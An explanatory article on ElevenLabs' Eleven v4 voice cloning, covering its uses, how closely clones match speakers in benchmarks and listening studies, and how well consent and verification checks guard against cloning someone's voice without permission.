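*Professional Voice Cloning* warns that a voice recorded in English will very likely speak Spanish with an English accent. Staniszewski and Dabkowski promise that v4 avoids this, so the warning probably describes the older models, but it still matters to anyone training a PVC on them.

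For an audiobook narrator, a professional voice clone on Multilingual v2 should be closer to the narrator's voice and steadier over a long chapter, while an instant clone on v4 responds better to direction. The Creator plan includes both methods, so the narrator can generate the same page with each before committing to a whole book.

### Other uses

Much of the ordinary demand for cloning comes from people who want to hear a draft. Advertisers try out several scripts before they book a studio, and developers test a voice in an app. YouTube creators use instant clones to narrate videos in their own voice without recording each one.

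Some companies want a voice that customers already know. Chess.com's Play Coach feature comments on the user's moves during a game, and the company used ElevenLabs to give it the voices of chess players and presenters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. No one could record a comment for every possible position, so the feature depends on synthetic speech.

In voice banking, people who may lose their speech record their voice while they still can, so that a clone can later speak whatever they type. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, often causes this loss, and throat cancer and multiple sclerosis can too. Limebear gives the example of Della Larsen, who learned in 2023 that she had ALS and recorded herself reading 30 children's books for her future grandchildren.

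Limebear recommends a professional voice clone (PVC) for this purpose, and a patient who starts early can make one. A patient who starts late may no longer be able to record half an hour of clear speech, or may not sound enough like their old recordings to pass live verification. Their only option in the app may then be an instant clone made from a home video or a saved voicemail. The ten-second minimum makes many more of these recordings usable, but the likeness may be rough, and there is no better recording to use instead.

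### Deleting a clone

To delete a clone, the user finds it in My Voices, clicks the three dots beside it, selects "Delete voice" and confirms. ElevenLabs cannot undo the deletion. Audio files the user has already downloaded remain.

Some voices take longer to remove. A user who has shared a clone in the Voice Library, ElevenLabs' public collection, must stop sharing it before deleting it. If they agreed to a notice period when sharing the voice, they must also wait for that period to end, according to ElevenLabs' *How do I delete a voice I've shared with the Voice Library?* Users can delete a PVC that failed verification once 24 hours have passed since the last attempt. An older ElevenLabs help article, *How do I delete voices from My Voices?*, instead tells users with an unverified PVC to contact customer support.

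Cancelling a subscription does not delete a professional clone. If the user drops below the Creator plan, the clone stays in the account but cannot be used until they upgrade again. According to ElevenLabs' *How can I delete my account?*, when a user closes their account, the company deletes the associated data under its terms and privacy policy, but it will not close an account that has an unpaid bill.

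## How closely a clone matches the speaker

Suppose the podcaster splices her corrected sentence into the episode. A new subscriber will notice it only if it sounds artificial. A more attentive listener may hear the voice change slightly between sentences, and the podcaster's sister may think the podcaster never says "over budget" like that. If the podcaster used the clone to phone a bank that recognises customers by voice, software would compare it with her stored recording. A clone can pass some of these tests and fail others. Most of the published results for v4 concern how good the speech sounds, not how closely it matches the speaker.

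| Question | How to test it | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Does it sound human? | Listeners label clips as real or AI-generated, or rate their naturalness | Listeners call clones real as often as genuine recordings |
| Does it sound like this person? | Listeners compare a clone with a genuine recording of the speaker saying something else | Clones score as high as a second genuine recording |
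| Would someone who knows the person accept it? | Friends or relatives judge clips from memory | They accept clones as often as genuine recordings, and reject strangers |
| Would speaker-recognition software accept it? | Software scores the clone against a stored recording | The score reaches the software's threshold |

The listening tests need genuine recordings as a baseline, because people do not always recognise even real voices. Suppose listeners say "same person" for 80% of pairs that contain a clone and a real recording of the speaker. That is an excellent result if they say it for 82% of pairs that contain two real recordings of the same speaker, and a mediocre one if they say it for 98%. The tests also need pairs from two different people, since a listener who always answers "same" would pass every clone.

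Synthesia (2025) used a reasonable design to compare the likeness of clones from its own voice model and four others, including ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2. It played sets of clips to 100 outside listeners and asked which clip sounded most like a reference recording of the same speaker reading different words. If the words had been the same, listeners could have matched the intonation of the sentence instead of the voice. But this method only ranks the models, so the winner may still be a poor likeness.

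### Scoring likeness with software

Speaker-recognition software compares the speaker embeddings of two recordings. The usual measure, cosine similarity, depends on the directions of the two lists of numbers:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The software calculates a · b by multiplying each number in list a by the number in the same position in list b, then adding the results. ‖a‖ is the length of list a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

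Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. If the podcaster's stored recording is (2, 1, 2) and her clone is (2, 2, 1), multiplying the matching numbers gives 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 8. Each list has a length of √9 = 3, so the similarity is 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89. A stranger at (2, 2, −1) would score 4 / 9 = 0.44. With a threshold of 0.70, the software accepts the clone and rejects the stranger.

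Now suppose that the podcaster phones with a cold and her embedding is (1, 2, 2). She also scores 8 / 9 = 0.89, so raising the threshold to 0.90 would reject both her and the clone. No threshold can separate a good clone from the real speaker when her voice has changed like this, which is one reason to run separate software that looks for signs of synthetic audio.

A threshold applies only to the software it was set for. In the VALL-E tests, genuine recordings of the same person averaged 0.754. On AMU-CAI's *Open Voice Cloning Leaderboard*, which also uses cosine similarity, the scores in the top row range from 0.76 to 0.89. These higher scores don't show that the clones match their speakers better than genuine recordings do, because the recordings differ and the scoring software probably does too.

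Average scores can also be misleading, because a model that averages just below the threshold at which software accepts a clone will still produce some clips above it. A v4 user can generate the same sentence as many times as they like and keep the best clip. Testers should therefore report the share of clips that pass, which is unconfirmed for v4.

*tts-bench*, an independent benchmark by 5uck1ess, scores naturalness, word errors and cloning similarity separately. It uses all three scores as "backstops" to blind votes by people. The project also has a separate board for 26 paid services, including ElevenLabs.

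### What v4's rankings measure

Staniszewski and Dabkowski's announcement reports that about 75% of listeners preferred v4 to competing models in blind tests, and that Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ranked it first.

Artificial Analysis runs two contests, which it calls arenas. Its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* explains that voters in both hear two clips of the same text, without the models' names, and must pick one. Most of the votes behind the published ratings come from a paid panel, which for English consists of native speakers living in the US or UK. In the Provider Voice Arena, ElevenLabs and its rivals use their own ready-made voices, normally eight for each model. A high rank there is weak evidence of how well v4 clones a voice, because v4 is not copying anyone's upload.

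This is probably the ranking that ElevenLabs cites. By 30 October, v4 Turbo was first with 1,336 points and v4 second with 1,334, according to 송 (2026), in *AssemblyAI-TTS-1, Eleven v4보다 5.3배 싸지만 청취 순위는 14위*, an article on the Korean news site Wikitree. The points are on the Elo scale, best known from chess, which converts a lead of d points into an expected share of wins:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

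Turbo and v4 are effectively tied, as Turbo's two-point lead gives it 50.3% of the votes between them. Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026) gave a margin of error of 16 points either way for the leader's score in June. AssemblyAI-TTS-1, in 14th place with 1,227 points, trailed v4 by 107, so v4 should win about 65% of the time against it.

v4 did better in ElevenLabs' own tests than in the arena. A chart in the announcement shows it winning between 65% and 81% of its comparisons. The lowest of those win rates equals the one expected for v4 against the 14th-placed model in the arena. A 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 190 points. ElevenLabs may have chosen weaker opponents, or texts that call for more acting, which it designed v4 to do well.

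In another preference test, Askable Labs (2026) had 17 models speak 100 emotional passages from recorded user interviews, then asked people to compare the results with each other and with the original recordings. In English, v4 lost 420 of its 1,630 comparisons, winning or tying about 74%. That is close to ElevenLabs' figure, but the rate depends heavily on the opponents, and several of them were small or older models. Against Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, v4's overall lead was only 2.0 points, with an uncertainty range of about −24 to 32, though it led clearly in French.

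In the same test, eight of the 17 models scored higher than the human recordings. Listeners marked the human recordings down for background noise, muffled sound and stumbling over words. Human recordings lost about three-quarters of the comparisons in which listeners complained about their quality. The models' higher scores are the clearest reason not to treat preference as a measure of identity, because nothing can sound more like a person than that person does.

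Listeners can even prefer a clone that sounds less like the speaker. Among the comments on v4's English losses, 34 called it dramatic or over the top and only six called it flat. Some listeners enjoy a dramatic reading, and it may win votes overall, but a clone of someone who talks in a level, slightly bored way should sound the same way.

The Controlled Voice Arena comes closer to measuring how well a clone matches the speaker, because its models have to clone voices. The English contest uses eight professionally recorded voices, and both clips in a pair imitate the same one. Artificial Analysis uses shared voices so that people compare naturalness, pronunciation and pacing instead of voting for the voice they like, although 송 describes the contest as a test of cloning fidelity. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* said that voters choose which clip "sounds more natural".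 A clone could therefore win even if it sounded smoother and more pleasant than the voice it was supposed to match.

In late September, the Chinese news item *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一* from 华尔街见闻 reported that Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS ranked first in this second arena with 1,177 points. V4's rank in that arena is unconfirmed.

AssemblyAI has tested how accurately v4 reads text with clones AssemblyAI made itself, but not how closely those clones match the speaker. The company gave five models the same 50 cloned voices and had them read 580 difficult items, such as phone numbers and codes. 송 reports that v4 read 93.6% correctly, compared with 93.7% for AssemblyAI's own model and 68.0% for ElevenLabs' older Flash v2.5. A v4 clone should therefore read the date of the podcaster's bridge correctly.

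### Likeness before and after v4

Hume, which has its own voice-cloning product, published a ranking of how closely cloned voices match the speaker on 10 September 2026, less than three weeks before v4 came out. *Meilleures API de clonage vocal en 2026* (2026), an article by AI agents on the French news site Le Fil IA, summarises it. Three people scored 11 models from 1 to 5 on how well they reproduced 25 reference voices, using seven texts. Fish Audio's s2-pro came first with 4.03, followed by Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 with 3.70 and ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 with 3.68. Eleven v3 came last with 2.91.

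With only three raters, the difference between second and third place isn't meaningful. The gap of 0.77 between ElevenLabs' two models is much harder to dismiss, especially because NetEase's listeners had also ranked v3 near the bottom for preserving timbre across languages. Hume and NetEase both compete with ElevenLabs, but they tested v3 separately, with different people and material.

In the ranking, the systems that sounded most natural did not always match the speaker most closely. Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 beta scored highest for naturalness, at 4.36, but ranked eighth for likeness.

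Staniszewski and Dabkowski promise "more authentic" cloning, and v4 could meet that description by improving greatly on v3, even if it does no better than Multilingual v2. One of ElevenLabs' co-founders has gone further and claimed "by far the best voice similarity". To support that, the company would need a test in which listeners or software compare clones from several models with the real speakers. Neither the 75% preference figure nor the first place at Artificial Analysis comes from such a test.

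On 9 October, Hume added v4 Turbo and v4 to a different leaderboard, Real World VoiceEQ, in third and fourth place out of 38, according to the listing of Hume's posts on Plushcap, a site that tracks technology companies' publicity. Because the leaderboards differ, comparing these positions with v3's last place for likeness would not show whether v4 is an improvement. Testing v4 on the 25 voices from September would allow a direct comparison.

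### What people make of voice clones

Researchers have studied listeners' reactions to clones in more detail than the companies have, but with older systems. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), participants judged a clone and a real recording of the cloned speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

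These figures suggest that many listeners heard the right person in a voice they could also recognise as synthetic. The clones passed as the right person four times in five, but as human only about two times in five. Barrington and colleagues released a first version of the paper by October 2024, about two years before v4, so their clones came from earlier technology. Newer models have probably improved most on naturalness, because public rankings reward it.

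Nadine Lavan's team at Queen Mary University of London studied only whether voices seem real. According to Speech Technology's *AI Voices Indistinguishable from Human Ones Study Finds*, the researchers used ElevenLabs to make 40 clones of real people, along with 40 synthetic voices that didn't copy anyone. Listeners judged the clones to be real 58% of the time and the human voices to be real 62% of the time. With equal numbers of each, they would be correct 52% of the time.

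The small gap between 58% and 62% means that listeners doubted the real people almost as often as they doubted the clones, so suspicion did little to help them tell the two apart. They also found some of the synthetic voices more trustworthy than the human ones.

Each clone in that study required "only a few minutes of voice recordings", as Lavan says in Queen Mary University of London's *AI generated voices now indistinguishable from real human voices*. That is too little for PVC, so these were presumably instant clones, but it is still many times the ten-second minimum. The result supports the claim that an ElevenLabs clone made from a good recording can pass as human, but it does not show how well a ten-second clone would do, or whether any of the 40 would have convinced someone who knew the speaker.

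The 2026 study in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, which found clones easier to understand in noise than the people they were cloned from, may have used much shorter recordings. The Acoustical Society of America says the technology needs only a few seconds of speech, and PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* says it needs ten.

The researchers are not sure what makes the clones clearer. The extra clarity helps people who have lost their speech and rely on a clone, but a clone that is consistently clearer than its owner is missing something about the owner's speech. A stranger would have no reason to mind, but a friend who is used to asking the person to repeat themselves might find the clarity odd.

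Results from one system may not hold for another. In *What determines the success of AI voice-cloned speech?*, Alter (2026) compared the rhythm, intonation and acoustics of clones from three systems. Alter begins by noting that listeners' ratings of naturalness and similarity are inconsistent, with some systems close to human quality and others noticeably artificial. Even two ElevenLabs models scored very differently in Hume's test, so v4 needs its own measurements.

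### How much a longer recording helps

Eleven v4 needs at least ten seconds of audio to clone a voice, and one to two minutes is recommended. How much closer the longer recording brings the clone to the speaker is unconfirmed, but a simple calculation shows why each added second should help less.

If each second of speech gives an independent estimate of a speaker's average voice, the random error in the combined estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the recording's length. An error of 100 at three seconds would fall to about 55 at ten seconds and 22 at sixty. The first seven extra seconds would remove nearly half of the original error, and the next fifty would remove about a third of it.

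Real speech does not fit this calculation exactly, because the speaker's mood, the microphone and the room stay much the same throughout a recording, so their effects do not average out however long it lasts. The calculation also does not account for the chance that a longer recording includes a question or a rare sound that the shorter one lacked. For some systems, such as the Turkish service in *Alania-2*, a long reference makes the clone worse, contrary to the square-root prediction.

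Existing comparisons of models do not separate the effect of the reference recording's length from the quality of the model. In its Controlled Voice Arena, Artificial Analysis gives the full recording to any model that accepts it and a cut version, typically 5 to 10 or 10 to 15 seconds, to models that limit its length. This is fair to customers, who face the same limits.

Le Fil IA also describes a comparison by the technology site MarkTechPost, which gave the same ten-second clip to the instant cloning modes of several companies, including ElevenLabs. Hume's mode needed a longer extract because it requires at least 15 seconds. The comparison appeared a week before v4. It used one voice and two sentences, too small a sample to show how well cloning would work for a typical speaker.

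A proper experiment on v4 would not be expensive. The tester would record perhaps twenty people for two minutes each and cut every recording into clips of 10, 30, 60 and 120 seconds, all starting at the same point. The tester would then make a clone from each clip and have every clone read the same new sentences several times. Listeners and software would compare the output with a genuine recording from another day, so that a clone doesn't score higher for copying the sound of the microphone. The experiment could not include three-second clips, because ElevenLabs' app would reject them.

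### Phone calls, stress and people who know the speaker

Ordinary use is less controlled than a listening test. A traditional phone line, for example, carries only frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes much of the hiss in an "s" and some of the fine detail that distinguishes voices. If the reference audio comes from a phone call, the model has less of the voice to copy and may also copy the sound of the line. A listener who hears the clone over the phone has less detail to tell it from the real speaker, and may blame the connection for anything that sounds strange.

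*RVCBench*, a benchmark for how well voice cloning holds up under realistic conditions, lists noisy reference audio and later processing of the output among the factors that can weaken cloning. But processing that lowers a clone's similarity score will usually lower the real speaker's score too, so a fair test over the phone would send both voices through the same line.

Listeners are used to poor phone connections, so a bad connection does not necessarily make them suspicious of a voice, whether it is real or cloned. One of Askable Labs' raters compared a human recording to a poor phone connection but still called it the best by far, because it sounded exactly like a real person.

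Fear and crying can make a voice strained or breathy, and cloning systems seem to copy such voices less well. The Acoustical Society of America published a summary of an experiment on cloning voices with dysphonia, a condition that makes the voice rough, strained or breathy. The experiment used 12 speakers, six of them with healthy voices. The systems copied healthy speech very well but had trouble with the disordered voices. These results may not apply to v4, which may be better than the systems tested, or to a healthy person in tears. Comparing a clone's distressed speech with real distressed speech by the same person would test this. The AMU-CAI leaderboard already lets users filter its scores by emotion.

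People who know the speaker have the most to compare a clone with, because they remember how the person laughs, where they pause, and which words they would never use. But they also recognise the person from very little, and may accept a rough likeness because they expect to hear that voice. It is hard to guess which effect is stronger, and we can't tell from tests in which strangers compare two clips. Neither of the large preference tests of v4 addresses this question. The voices in Artificial Analysis' cloning contest come from professional recordings, and the voters are paid panellists who presumably do not know the speakers. Askable Labs used emotional material, but asked people which clip they preferred, not whose voice it was.

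The podcaster could test the clone by playing her sister ten short clips over the phone, tossing a coin each time to choose between a genuine recording and the clone, and asking which it is. Someone who was only guessing would get nine or more right about 1% of the time, so a score of at least nine would be good evidence that her sister can hear the difference. A lower score would be much weaker evidence that she can't, because a listener who could tell the two apart 70% of the time would still score below nine in about 85% of such tests. A test with a hundred clips might reveal a difference that ten clips miss.

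## Consent and verification before a clone is made

Before the podcaster could save her clone, ElevenLabs asked her to confirm that she had the right and the consent to clone the voice. She could do so truthfully because the voice was her own. A stranger who uploaded the same episode would see the same request and could confirm it without having her consent.

Her confirmation is a consent attestation, one of four checks a company can make before it lets a clone be used to generate speech. The others are voice verification, customer screening, and blocking of listed voices.

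### What each check can prove

An attestation proves that the user made a statement, not that the statement was true, and it gives the company no information about the speaker. But it may make a person reconsider cloning a colleague as a joke, and someone who lied can't later claim they didn't know the rule.

In voice verification, a person speaks set words live, and software compares the result with the reference audio. ElevenLabs calls its version a voice captcha. For PVC, according to Limebear, the user records some short samples, which ElevenLabs compares with the longer recordings already uploaded. The software presumably scores how similar the two voices are and applies a threshold, as a bank's speaker-recognition system does. A pass is good evidence that the person in the recordings took part, if the software can distinguish a live speaker from a recording or a synthetic voice.

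Passing the voice captcha is weak evidence of consent. In its technical explainer, ElevenLabs concedes that verification cannot guarantee that a recording belongs to the requester, "only that the requester was present and actively participating". Someone can also be present without knowing what they are agreeing to. Suppose an actor passed the check in March for a museum audio guide. By October the same instant clone could speak v4's 90-odd languages and follow a written direction to sound furious. She could hardly have given informed consent to abilities that arrived in September. A contract can limit later uses, but the captcha does not check contracts.

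Customer screening checks the account holder, who may not be the speaker. A company might ask for an identity document, a payment card or proof that a business exists. ElevenLabs says in *Safety* that it vets customers when they sign up, but doesn't say how. IVC needs a paid plan, so most users will have given payment details. A card payment shows that somebody with access to the card opened the account. The payment record is most useful if an investigator later needs to trace a clip, and it may deter people who realise that.

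The fourth check compares an upload with a list of voices that users may not clone, which ElevenLabs calls "no-go voices". The company changed its policy on impersonating public figures in February 2024, after someone used its software to fake a phone call from President Biden, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*. By March 2025 the list covered hundreds of public figures, as Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* reported. The check does not rely on the user's honesty or require the speaker to do anything, but it does not protect people who are not on the list, which is nearly everyone.

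A longer list would protect more people, but it would also cause more false alarms. Suppose the software wrongly matches an innocent upload to a given listed voice once in 10,000 comparisons. With 500 voices on the list, the chance that an innocent upload matches at least one of them is

1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 5%

If each comparison had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, an innocent customer checked against a list of 11,000 blocked voices would have about a 67% chance of being flagged. That is roughly the number of voices Limebear gives for ElevenLabs' public Voice Library. The error rate is invented, and real comparisons are not fully independent, but a company that extends its list must either require a closer match, and so miss more genuine matches, or stop more innocent customers. It could treat a match as a reason to ask for verification instead of a reason to refuse.

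OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) covered tests which found that protections for politicians' voices could fail. How often ElevenLabs' list of no-go voices fails now is unconfirmed. In an April 2026 letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the company how many attempts to clone a no-go voice it had detected, how many it had stopped while the user was still making the clone, and what percentage it thought it caught. ElevenLabs' safety page has none of these numbers, though the company acknowledges there that its safeguards sometimes miss malicious users and sometimes block good ones.

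Hassan also asked how ElevenLabs prevents the cloning of children's voices, which its terms prohibit. Only one of the four checks, the attestation, directly addresses this, and it works only if the user is honest. A child can pass voice verification because the child is the speaker.

### Which checks apply to an instant clone

ElevenLabs gives conflicting accounts of the checks required for an instant clone. In its technical explainer, as of November 2026, it says that both instant and professional voice cloning "include a voice verification step". In its guide to instant voice cloning from the same month, the only check it describes between upload and finished clone is the user's confirmation that they have the right and consent to clone the voice.

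The company's blog posts from August and September mostly agree with the guide. In one, Limebear lists "Consent confirmation" as the check for IVC and "Voice verification required" for PVC, but the summary at the top says that ElevenLabs requires consent and voice verification "before cloning", as if that applied to both. In the guide to the API, Limebear says that every clone needs an attestation and that PVC adds a recorded statement by the speaker. The ElevenLabs safety page, which carries a banner for v4, also mentions technological verification only for PVC.

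This puts the technical explainer in the minority, but counting pages isn't very strong evidence, because writers at one company copy from each other. The API reference is better evidence, since developers write software that depends on it. According to ElevenLabs' *Create IVC voice*, as it stood in late November 2026, a successful request for an instant clone returns the new voice's ID and a field called `requires_verification`, which is either true or false. This field would be of little use if every instant clone needed verification, or if none did.

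Verification for IVC is probably conditional. ElevenLabs accepts some instant clones on the user's word and holds others until somebody verifies them. The step described in the technical explainer does exist, but not everyone goes through it.

The reference lists one trigger for verification, which is a match between the samples and a protected voice in the Voice Library. The new clone then "requires verification before use", but the developer can add the library's version of the voice instead. This is the gentler response to a match described above, and it protects people who are not famous, such as voice actors who license their voices through the library. It seems to be recent, since the June 2026 version of ElevenLabs' *Create IVC voice* already had the verification field but did not mention library matches.

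Famous voices also appear to trigger verification. Sync, a company that uses ElevenLabs for its text-to-speech feature, published a help article dated January 2026 called *Why am I getting "The voice may violate ElevenLabs Terms of Service"*. It explains an error message warning that the voice may break ElevenLabs' terms and "requires verification". According to Sync, ElevenLabs automatically flags voices of public figures and imitations of restricted material, among other things. The error appears when the user tries to generate speech, so an account can contain a clone that the user can't generate speech with.

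Neither Sync's explanation nor the API reference covers how the owner of a flagged instant clone completes the verification. The share of instant clones that ElevenLabs flags is also unconfirmed, and so is whether it uses other triggers, such as a suspicious account.

All of this applies to both v4 and older models, because the checks on creating a clone come before the choice of model. The request that creates an instant clone includes a name, the audio files and a few optional details, but no model. In the app, too, the user confirms consent and saves the voice before selecting v4. A user can therefore clone an ordinary person's voice and use it in v4 just by confirming consent, unless something about the voice or the account triggers a further check.

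### Cloning through another company's software

Verifying consent is harder when a podcast-editing company offers repairs inside its own software. A podcaster uploads her recording to the editing company, whose software sends it to ElevenLabs with the company's API key. ElevenLabs has screened the company but may know nothing about the podcaster.

The API request to create a clone has no field for consent. Limebear says the API requires an attestation for every clone, so the attestation most likely comes from the terms the account holder accepted. In practice, a business makes one standing promise that covers the voices of people it may never meet. Limebear advises developers whose customers can clone voices to collect consent themselves, and adds that a provider which makes it easy to clone anyone "may attract misuse".

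ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated on 9 October 2026, applies to anyone who uses its services directly, through a reseller or through an app built on its technology. However, ElevenLabs' screening may not cover people who use those apps. If only the app's developer can see who is uploading what, enforcement depends on the developer's own checks. Two apps that use v4 could therefore have very different consent checks, with one asking each speaker for a recorded statement and the other requiring only a ticked box.

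PVC is stricter through the API as well. ElevenLabs' *Verify PVC verification captcha* describes a request in which the developer's software submits a recording of the user for checking. ElevenLabs' *Request PVC manual verification* describes an alternative, in which the user sends documents and an optional explanation for manual review.

### The Consumer Reports assessment

The best-known outside test of these checks is from March 2025, a year and a half before v4. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, examined Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It published its findings with Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*

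IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that researchers took existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee and tried to clone the voice with each product. The researchers also sent the companies questions in November 2024, according to Claburn, who covered the study for the technology site The Register.

ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify required only a ticked box or a similar statement. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reported that researchers could "easily create" a clone from publicly accessible audio with these four, with no technical check that the speaker had agreed. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but the researchers easily got around this. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which NBC Miami called "somewhat effective". News reports differ on whether four or five of the companies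 failed, depending on whether they count Resemble AI's check as a safeguard.

ElevenLabs screened customers slightly better than four other companies did. Claburn reports that Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify required only a name and an email address to open an account. ElevenLabs charged $5 to make a clone, which left a payment record, although Biometric Update called the price "not much of a barrier".

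ElevenLabs replied that it already used safeguards including customer screening, a voice captcha and no-go voices, and that it was adding signed data about origin to its audio. The reply is compatible with the finding, because none of these safeguards prevented a customer from making an instant clone from an ordinary person's recording. The researchers had cloned an employee, who was presumably not on a list of public figures. The captcha was part of PVC, and screening would have shown only that a customer had paid.

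The study tested whether six products had any technical consent check, and a single clone made without one is enough to answer that. It used only one employee's voice, so it cannot show how often each check fails. According to Hassan's letter, the news outlet Proof had looked at eight voice cloning platforms in 2024 and found that most made little or no attempt to confirm consent.

In the second half of 2026, after the Consumer Reports test, ElevenLabs began holding back instant clones that match protected library voices. The cheapest plan that allows cloning costs $6 a month, about the same as at the time of the test. Consumer Reports tested instant cloning of a private individual's voice, for which the app's published steps are still an upload and a confirmation. Repeating the test on v4 would show whether ElevenLabs now flags such voices in practice.

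Other companies have also acted, though not always to much effect. Speechify now shows users a script to read. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared in July, alleges that Speechify does not check whether users have read the script and that the tick-box still verifies nothing. These are a campaign group's draft allegations, based on its own tests of the product. If they are correct, the unchecked script may be worse than a tick-box alone, because people will assume it protects them.

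### Consent recordings at Google and OpenAI

Constantin reports that users of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS have to supply a 30-second sample of the voice and a recording of its owner giving consent aloud. Google's system checks that the same person is speaking in both recordings before it creates the clone.

Unlike ElevenLabs' captcha for PVC, Google's check uses a recording that the user supplies, according to Constantin, so the speaker may not need to be at the user's computer. A studio could perhaps have an actor in another city record the statement on her phone and send it. This may be less secure, since a live prompt with unpredictable words is harder to prepare for. How often Google's check wrongly accepts or rejects a recording is unconfirmed.

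OpenAI has a similar requirement and describes it in more detail. The speaker has to read a fixed sentence declaring that they own the voice and agree to let OpenAI make a synthetic model of it. Verification fails if they change the wording, and the voice has to match the sample. OpenAI's customer screening is also much stricter than requiring a card payment. It limits cloning from recordings to "eligible customers", who apply through its sales team, and allows each organisation 20 such voices.

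For its live conversation model, OpenAI asks for a voice sample of 10 to 60 seconds with at least five seconds of speech. The minimum in ElevenLabs' app is also 10 seconds, so a company can accept very short samples and still ask for a consent recording. ElevenLabs' weaker check on instant clones is a product choice, not a technical requirement of cloning from short samples.

The recording is also short. OpenAI's English consent sentence has 21 words, which take about eight seconds to say at an ordinary pace. Language may be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI publishes the sentence in 16 languages, while v4 supports more than 90, and a speaker who knows none of the 16 would have to read out a statement they do not understand.

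Even with a perfect match, the consent sentence covers only the creation of a model, as in the case of the actor's museum guide. It doesn't mention who will use the model, for how long, or what it will say, and OpenAI allows one consent recording to support several clones of the same speaker.

### Four cases

The results of the checks depend on whether the speaker can take part and whether the user is honest. The table shows the results if the software makes no mistakes.

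| Whose voice | Instant clone at ElevenLabs | Professional clone at ElevenLabs | Clone at Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | A truthful confirmation | The user passes the live check | The user records consent |
| An actor who signed a release | A truthful confirmation by the studio | The actor has to make the clone | The actor records consent |
| A dead parent | The user's word, though the parent can no longer agree | Nobody can pass the live check | Refused, unless a consent recording exists |
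| A stranger in an online clip | A false confirmation, unless ElevenLabs flags the voice | The user fails the live check | Refused without the stranger's recording |

Verification would usually be a small nuisance for the podcaster, but it might be a large one if she had a cold or had changed her microphone since the episode. In *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice Clone (PVC)?*, ElevenLabs advises users to make the live recording sound like the uploaded audio. A user who runs out of attempts has to ask customer support to reset them or wait 24 hours, which would not be worthwhile just to correct one sentence.

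An actor's signed release is better evidence of informed consent than any voice match, because it can name the production, the languages, the fee and the end date. ElevenLabs does not ask to see the release in its app, so studios go through the same step whether or not they have a careful one. A consent recording would distinguish between these studios in most cases and would take the actor a few seconds. It would not reveal that a release for one game has no clause about the sequel.

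A daughter who wants to clone her late father's voice has perhaps two voicemails and a wedding video. She means no harm, but the app asks her to confirm that she has the right and consent to clone it. The law where she lives determines whether relatives can hold that right. Only people who knew her father can judge whether he would have agreed, and they may disagree. An attestation would let her decide alone, while a live check would prevent the clone even if he had asked for one in his will.

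If her father recorded his consent while he was alive, that recording could serve her better than either. People who bank their voices before an illness could record their consent in the same session, naming who may use the clone and for what. A company would then need a rule for accepting old recordings, and ElevenLabs publishes none for instant clones.

Cloning a stranger's voice from a clip is the most important case for impersonation, and the attestation gives almost no protection against it because it relies on the honesty of the one person who has a reason to lie. Screening may leave a record that leads to that person. The blocked list helps if the stranger is famous, and the library match helps if the stranger has a protected voice there. Otherwise, only voice verification would stop the clone, because the stranger is not present and has not agreed to speak.

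### What stricter verification would cost

ElevenLabs says in its safety policy that it tries to "maximize friction for bad actors" while keeping the experience seamless for everyone else. An attestation cannot do this because ticking a box is equally easy for both groups. Voice verification comes closer because it is quick when the speaker is present but a serious obstacle for anyone trying to clone the voice of someone who is absent.

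Verifying speakers before making a clone would turn away some honest users. Suppose 10,000 users each make one request for a clone, 100 of them without permission. If the software wrongly rejects 5% of genuine speakers and wrongly accepts 5% of impostors, it would stop 95 impostors and reject 495 honest users, about five for every impostor stopped.

Allowing retries helps honest users but also lets more impostors through. If everyone gets three independent attempts, only about one of the 9,900 honest users fails all three (9,900 × 0.05³ ≈ 1.2), but around 14 impostors pass instead of five. A company therefore has reason to limit attempts, as ElevenLabs does for PVC. The rates here are made up, as ElevenLabs does not publish its own.

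Verification attempts are not independent for the people with the most to lose. Someone whose speech has deteriorated through ALS will fail the third attempt for the same reason as the first, and someone who can no longer speak cannot attempt verification at all. An instant clone is their only remaining option, and a rule with no exceptions would take it away.

Manual review is the exception, and ElevenLabs already has a form of it for PVC. A patient could send a doctor's letter, an identity document and a short statement, and perhaps confirm by video call that they want the clone. ElevenLabs' API reference mentions only "verification documents", so it is unconfirmed whether the company accepts this kind of evidence. Review takes staff and time, and some patients have little time. People can also forge documents, though forging a letter for each victim is slower and riskier than ticking a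 consent box.

Licensed studios would face less of a burden, since most can ask an actor to read one more sentence during the recording session. Archival recordings are harder when the studio has a valid contract but the actor has retired, fallen ill or died. Those cases could go through the same review, with the contract as evidence. A studio that clones hundreds of voices might instead undergo stricter screening once and then upload its own consent records, which ElevenLabs would audit at random.

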